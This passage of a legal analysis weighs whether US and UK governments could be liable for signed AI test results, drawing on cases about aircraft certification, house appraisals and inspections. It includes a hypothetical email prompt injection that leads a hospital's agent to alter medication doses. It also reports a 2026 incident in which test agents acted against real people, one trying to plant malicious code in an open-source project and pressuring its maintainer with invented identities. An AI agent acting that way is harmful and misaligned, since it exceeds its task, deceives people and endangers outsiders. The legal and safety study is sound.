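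The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* adds that the government does not pay punitive damages and is not subject to strict liability (liability without fault). A separate statute generally stops people from suing federal employees personally for negligence at work, so the official who signed a result would seldom be at risk of personal liability.

### Certified aircraft and licensed vaccines

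In July 1973 a fire broke out in a lavatory on a Boeing 707 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and 124 of the 135 people on board died. The airline, Varig, and the passengers' families sued the US government, which had certified the design in 1958. They argued that the lavatory's towel bin did not meet the government's own rules on containing fire. The courts heard the case together with one about a small plane that had crashed near Las Vegas after its cabin heater caused a fire. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the heater, and the owner had relied partly on that approval when buying the plane.

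In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the discretionary function exception protected the government from liability for certifying two aircraft that later caught fire. There was no sign that any official had inspected the waste bin or the cabin heater blamed for the fires. The FAA had fewer than 400 engineers, so it left the testing to manufacturers and spot-checked their work. The Court treated both the choice of spot checks and an inspector's decision about how far to trust a particular manufacturer as policy judgements about how to use limited staff. It described the FAA's duty as "to promote safety in air transportation, not to insure it".

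Rice (1985) complained that the ruling in *United States v. Varig* had further confused the law on negligent inspections, but courts still follow the ruling. In *Holbrook v. United States* (2012), an appeal court held that the exception also covered an FAA inspector's certification of an individual aircraft. The US centre could expect similar protection if it missed something because it ran a week of automated tests instead of several weeks of expert red-teaming.

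The U.S. Supreme Court set out limits to this protection in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he took an oral polio vaccine in 1979. Within a month he had severe polio, which left him almost completely paralysed. His family argued that one federal agency had licensed the vaccine without receiving the required test data, and that another had approved a batch that failed safety standards.

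The justices asked whether the officials had a choice about what to do and, if so, whether it was the kind of choice that rests on public policy. The law required the licensing agency to have the test data before issuing a licence, so it had no discretion to skip that step. The rules on batches were looser, but the family said the agency had adopted its own policy of testing every batch and blocking any that failed. If that was true and the policy left no room for judgement, the exception would not apply there either. The Court did not decide whether the government would be protected if staff had followed every step and reached the wrong answer, which depended on whether judging compliance involved policy or only science.

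The ruling let the Berkovitz claim proceed without deciding who was at fault. Other families later won. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland dealt with seven polio cases together in *In Re Sabin Oral Polio Vaccine Prod. Liability Lit* (1991). According to *FDA liable for polio vaccine* by Kreindler, a law firm that acted for the claimants, the court held the government liable for breaking mandatory rules, and an appeal court agreed.

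Binding procedures can come from low levels of an agency. After an oak limb killed two boys in a Yosemite campground, their families relied on a park directive that required staff to rate hazardous trees on a seven-point system. On appeal in 2019, the court revived their negligence claims, according to Midpage's summary, *Daniel Kim v. United States*. Carelessness can also fall outside the exception. Democracy Forward cites a New York court's view that an official's "lazy or careless" failure to do a job involves no policy. Misreading an AI test log would probably count as such carelessness.

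### A faulty house appraisal

In *United States v. Neustadt* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1961), a couple had bought a house in Alexandria, Virginia, for $24,000 after a federal housing agency inspected it for mortgage insurance and valued it at $22,750. Within a month of their moving in, the walls and ceilings cracked because water had made the clay under the foundations shift. The trial court found that the house had been worth $16,000 and awarded the couple the $8,000 difference.

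The Supreme Court reversed the award. It held that the misrepresentation exception covers careless statements as well as lies. It also held that the couple could not avoid the exception by blaming the inspection instead of the appraisal, because they had lost money by believing a wrong statement.

The justices relied partly on a case in which federal inspectors wrongly reported that a farmer's cattle were diseased, leading the farmer to sell them at a low price. The farmer's claim against the government also failed. A developer that lost customers because of a mistaken government result would be in much the same position, and would also have to overcome the exceptions for libel and interference with contract.

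The claimant did better in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Block v. Neal* (1983). Onilea Neal had a federal loan to build a prefabricated house in Tennessee. An official inspected the site three times and reported that the work matched the approved plans. The heat pump then failed, and a later inspection found 13 more defects. The Court held that the misrepresentation exception did not bar Neal's claim, because the claim was about how officials had supervised the builder. The officials could have rejected bad materials or withheld the final payment, which might have prevented the defects. A better appraisal of the Neustadts' house would only have told them not to pay so much for it, without changing its condition.

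The US centre's work can resemble either case. If the centre tests a model and signs its findings, better work would change only what readers know, as in *Neustadt*. If it also undertakes to make sure the developer has fixed a flaw before release, someone injured by the flaw could argue that the centre failed as a supervisor, as in *Block*.

Both cases concerned money, and in both the Court described misrepresentation as largely a matter of financial loss. In *Abbey v. USA* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied the exception to claims about damage to health. San Francisco had leased part of a contaminated naval shipyard for its police, relying on the Navy's statements that the site was safe. Police employees said that working there had damaged their health. The Navy had not made the statements to these employees, and the employees had not relied on them, but the court still dismissed the case.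 It held that Congress had barred every claim "arising out of" misrepresentation, including claims by people whose employer had believed it. SCOTUSblog's *Abbey v. United States* records that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2025.

The same court had already rejected another claim in a smaller case. Police arrested a woman who was collecting painkillers for a toothache after a federally funded clinic wrongly told the pharmacy that she was not a patient (Ninth Circuit, 2021).

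### Why binding procedures may cost little

After *Berkovitz*, a cautious agency lawyer might advise the US centre to keep its test procedures vague. If the centre adopts a rule that two people must audit every log before anyone signs a result, and staff skip the audit, it can no longer argue that it was using its discretion. It probably could still argue this if a guideline said only that staff "should normally" audit logs.

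Vague procedures would make a signed result less trustworthy and would usually bring little legal benefit. A claimant has to get past every exception that applies, and if the centre skips the audit, it loses only the exception for discretionary decisions. The misrepresentation exception should still bar the claim, because the claimant's loss came from relying on a wrong statement. The centre can therefore bind itself to a strict procedure at little legal risk, as long as it produces only a statement.

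The government's liability risk grows if it also controls whether a model is released. In *Berkovitz*, the agencies had let a vaccine onto the market, which is an act as well as a statement. If developers needed the centre's signature to release a model, a person injured by the model could make the same complaint. The misrepresentation exception would then protect the government less, and a skipped step would matter much more. Government lawyers therefore have their own reason to want test results kept separate from release decisions.

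### Crown liability and the duty of care

British law has no equivalent list of exceptions for discretion and misrepresentation. Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, people can sue the Crown, meaning central government, for wrongs by its staff much as they could sue a private employer. The UK institute is part of a government department, so the claim would be against that department. In August 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) still placed the institute in DSIT, its former department. Under the Act, a claimant with reasonable doubt about which department to sue can sue the Attorney General instead.

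British judges limit claims through the duty of care. A person who acts carelessly is liable only to people they had a duty to be careful towards, and judges are reluctant to find such a duty when careless words caused only financial loss.

In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to a person who relies on it. An advertising agency had asked whether a client could pay its debts, and the client's bank gave a favourable reference. The client later failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The court ruled against the agency because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility".

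*Caparo v Dickman* (1990) limited the duty. Caparo bought shares in a company whose audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, then took over the company. It sued the auditors, claiming that the company had actually lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty as an investor. Auditors check a company's accounts so that its shareholders can oversee the management, but Caparo had used them to decide whether to buy. People who make a statement are normally liable only to those they expected to rely on it, and only for the purpose they had in mind.

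A British couple in the Neustadts' position could win their case. In *Harris v Wyre Forest District Council* (1989), a council had valued a house before lending a couple the money to buy it. The couple never saw the valuation, but assumed from the loan offer that the house was sound. The house had serious structural faults, and the House of Lords held the council liable because it knew that buyers of modest homes would rely on its valuation, and the couple had paid for it.

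In *Reeman v Department of Transport* (1997), the Reemans had bought a fishing boat that had an official safety certificate. A government surveyor had made a mistake about the boat's stability, and without a valid certificate it was almost worthless. The Court of Appeal found that the government owed the Reemans no duty of care, because the certificate was meant to keep people safe at sea, not to protect buyers from financial loss. An institute that tested models for public safety could use the same defence if a buyer sued over a financial loss.

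### The passenger and the owner

Courts are more willing to find a duty of care when a careless certificate leads to physical injury. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), a passenger was hurt when a home-built light aircraft crashed. An inspector from the Popular Flying Association, a private body with an official role in approving such planes, had certified it as fit to fly. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector and the association both owed the passenger a duty of care, because the plane could not legally have flown without the certificate and the inspection was meant to protect passengers, among others. The duty did not depend on the passenger having read the certificate.

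Three years earlier, in *Philcox v Civil Aviation Authority* (1995), the same court had rejected a claim by the owner of a crashed light aircraft, who blamed the regulator for certifying it as airworthy. The judges said that the owner was responsible for maintaining the aircraft, and that the regulator checked aircraft to protect the public from owners who maintained them badly, not to protect owners from their own mistakes.

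Physical damage doesn't always give rise to a duty of care. In the *Nicholas H* case (1995), a surveyor let a damaged ship continue its voyage after temporary repairs, and it sank with cargo worth about $6 million. The House of Lords held that the surveyor's organisation was not liable to the cargo owners, because it worked for the safety of life and ships at sea and shipping law already divided the risk to cargo between the shipowner and the cargo owners.

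Later rulings have treated public bodies more like private people. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), two police officers struggling with a suspect knocked over a 76-year-old passer-by. The UK Supreme Court held that the police had to take reasonable care not to injure her. It also told judges to start from established cases rather than use *Caparo* as a general test of whether a duty would be fair. *N v Poole Borough Council* (2019) confirmed that public bodies, like private people, are not usually liable for failing to protect someone from a third party.

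In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), police attended an accident on an icy road, put up a warning sign, and later removed it and left. Another driver then died in a collision on the same stretch. The Supreme Court held that the police owed no duty because they had not made the road more dangerous than they found it. By the same reasoning, the UK institute would probably not be liable for deciding not to test a model, or for testing it and saying nothing. But if it published a wrong result that led someone to use a dangerous model, it might have made matters worse.

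### Harsh results and leaks in Britain and America

A developer whose model got an unfairly bad result would probably struggle to win a negligence claim in Britain too. In *Harris v Evans* (1998), a safety inspector had told local councils that a man's crane was unsuitable for bungee jumping, and his business suffered. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed him no duty of care, partly because fear of such claims might make inspectors too timid. The developer could sue for libel, but a company must show serious financial loss, and the law protects responsible statements on matters of public interest.

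The institute would face a greater risk of liability if it attached a bad result to the wrong model. In *Sebry v Companies House* (2015), a clerk recorded in the public register that Taylor & Sons, a Welsh engineering firm, was being wound up, when the order was against an unrelated company called Taylor and Son. Suppliers and lenders lost confidence and the firm collapsed. The High Court held that the registrar owed the firm a duty to take care to record the order against the right company. A model digest would help to prevent this kind of mistake, and an institute that had the digest but didn't check it would find it hard to argue that it had taken care.

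In both countries, government liability is clearest for leaks. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, officials have no discretion to disclose a company's secrets. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), a drug company said that the Food and Drug Administration had posted the company's trade secrets online. The appeals court held that the discretionary function exception did not protect the agency. In Britain, the developer could sue for breach of confidence and perhaps for breach of contract, depending on its agreement with the institute.

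### A hospital relies on a signed result

Suppose a government tester makes 100 attempts to hijack an AI agent with hidden instructions. Twenty succeed, but staff misread the logs and sign a result of two successful attempts. A hospital reads the result, buys the model and lets it update medication records. An attacker then hides an instruction in an email, and the agent changes several patients' doses. The patients fall ill, and the hospital has to compensate them and spends $3 million repairing its records.

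In the United States, the hospital would almost certainly not recover its $3 million from the government because, like the Neustadts, it lost money by relying on a wrong official statement.

The patients' prospects would depend on where they sued. A court in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, would probably dismiss the claim even though the patients never saw the result, because the San Francisco police employees had not seen theirs either. Elsewhere, the patients could argue that the Supreme Court meant the exception to cover only financial loss. The discretionary function exception would be less of an obstacle, since misreading a log is not a policy choice. The patients would still have to show that state law made a tester responsible to people it had never dealt with.

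A hospital that has paid compensation to its patients may ask others at fault to contribute. A university sought a contribution from the government after losing a state-court case over polio vaccine. A trial judge held that the government had to contribute, but the Fourth Circuit reversed that decision in *US v SLU*. The hospital would do better to pursue the developer, whose sales contract may include a promise about security.

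In Britain, the hospital's own claim would depend heavily on how it got the result. If it found a general report on the institute's website, *Caparo* would probably defeat the claim. If the institute sent the hospital the signed file, knowing that the hospital was about to buy the model for this purpose, the case would look more like *Hedley Byrne*. A case in which the institute gave the developer a signed file to show to customers would fall between the two.

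The British patients resemble the passenger in *Perrett*, while the hospital, which chose the model and gave it access to medication records, is more like the aircraft's owner in *Philcox*. The patients would have an arguable case against the institute, but a weaker one than the passenger's, because the developer could have sold the model without any government result, while the plane needed its certificate to fly. The institute had also tested for one weakness and never declared the model fit for hospital use. In practice the patients would sue the hospital, which certainly owed them a duty. The hospital could seek a contribution from the institute only if the institute was itself liable to the patients.

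### Disclaimers and signatures

A disclaimer would change little in the United States, where the misrepresentation exception already shields the government from most of this liability. The Neustadts' appraisal form stated that the official value "does not establish sales price", but the Supreme Court ruled against them because of the exception, without needing to rely on that warning.

Disclaimers matter more in Britain, but the law limits them. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which applies to government departments as well as businesses, prevents a notice from excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence. A notice can exclude liability for other losses only if that is reasonable. In *Harris v Wyre Forest*, the House of Lords held that it was unreasonable for the council to rely on its disclaimer against ordinary home buyers. Courts would be less sympathetic to a hospital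 with its own technical staff and lawyers, especially if the institute had tested the model free of charge. The no-warranty wording that the UK institute used in 2024 might therefore defeat the hospital's claim for its repair costs, but it could not defeat the patients' claim if the institute otherwise owed them a duty.

Stating the limits of a test is safer than disclaiming responsibility for it. A hospital can understand what the result means if it reads "We made 100 attempts, all in English, and did not test the model with medical records." If it ignored that statement, it would find it hard to show that it had reasonably relied on the result.

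A digital signature by itself probably adds no duty beyond those a published report already creates. Courts look at who made a statement, for whom and for what purpose, and a signature only makes it easier to prove who made it. That evidence helps claimants, but most of the claims above would depend on other issues.

Signing could still increase liability indirectly in Britain, because a government that designs a signed file for developers to pass on to buyers and insurers can hardly deny that it expected them to rely on it. The institute could reduce this risk by naming the intended readers and uses in the signed text, but that would make the file less useful to everyone else.

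A public list of corrected and withdrawn results would raise a separate problem, because people would come to depend on it. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), a vessel ran aground after the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse failed, and the Supreme Court let the cargo's owners sue. The Court later explained in *Neustadt* that neglecting a lighthouse is not misrepresentation in the legal sense. If the US centre knew that a result was wrong but forgot to mark it as withdrawn, an injured patient would compare the list to the lighthouse, and the government would compare it to the house appraisal in *Neustadt*. The patient's argument seems reasonable, but it might well fail in the Ninth Circuit after *Abbey*.

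### The August 2026 incident

The UK cyber test in which agents acted against real people and organisations took place in late July 2026, and the institute disclosed it in August. According to AISI, staff were comparing seven models on simulated networks, and agents did this in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, but that person refused.

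The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They found no resulting real-world harm. The institute told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. The institute also planned an independent review by METR.

AISI acknowledged that it had contributed by deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' cyber filters. It had also set up some instructions wrongly, which led agents to treat the task as impossible without going beyond it. Nobody monitored the runs live for this kind of behaviour, and AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved.

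If the code had gone in and damaged other people's computers, an English court would have asked whether the institute had taken reasonable care in running the test, and the law on wrong statements would have had little relevance. An AI agent is not a legal person or an employee, so the court would probably have treated it as equipment operated by the institute. Even if the court had compared the agent to a third party, *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) would have helped the claimant. In that case, young offenders in state custody damaged a yacht while their guards slept, and the House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable because it had control of the offenders.

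The institute's best defence would be that it could not have foreseen what happened. It said the behaviour was of "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". That defence will be much weaker next time, for this institute and any other tester that has read the report. The people affected in July would have little to claim for, since English negligence law seldom compensates for wasted time or annoyance alone. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service, so it might have a contract claim, but it would have to show a loss.

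The victim's location also affects which law applies and where the victim can sue. An English court would normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. A victim in the United States would probably have to sue the British government in Britain, because state immunity would probably block a claim in an American court. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American in Maryland said that the Ethiopian government had infected his computer with spyware. The appeal court dismissed the claim because part of the alleged wrong had taken place abroad.

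If the US centre had run the same test, the Federal Tort Claims Act would apply, and its exception for foreign claims would bar claims by anyone harmed abroad. The government could defend the decision to allow internet access as a policy choice between realism and safety. It would have more trouble defending the faulty instructions, which look like an ordinary mistake.

The government might also argue that the claim arose out of deceit, since the agent had lied to people. A claimant could answer, as Neal did, that the complaint was about poor supervision. Otherwise the government could escape liability for a badly run test because its agent had lied while doing the damage. In *Block*, the justices rejected a similar result, warning that it would let the government shield itself "by adding misrepresentations" to its other wrongs.
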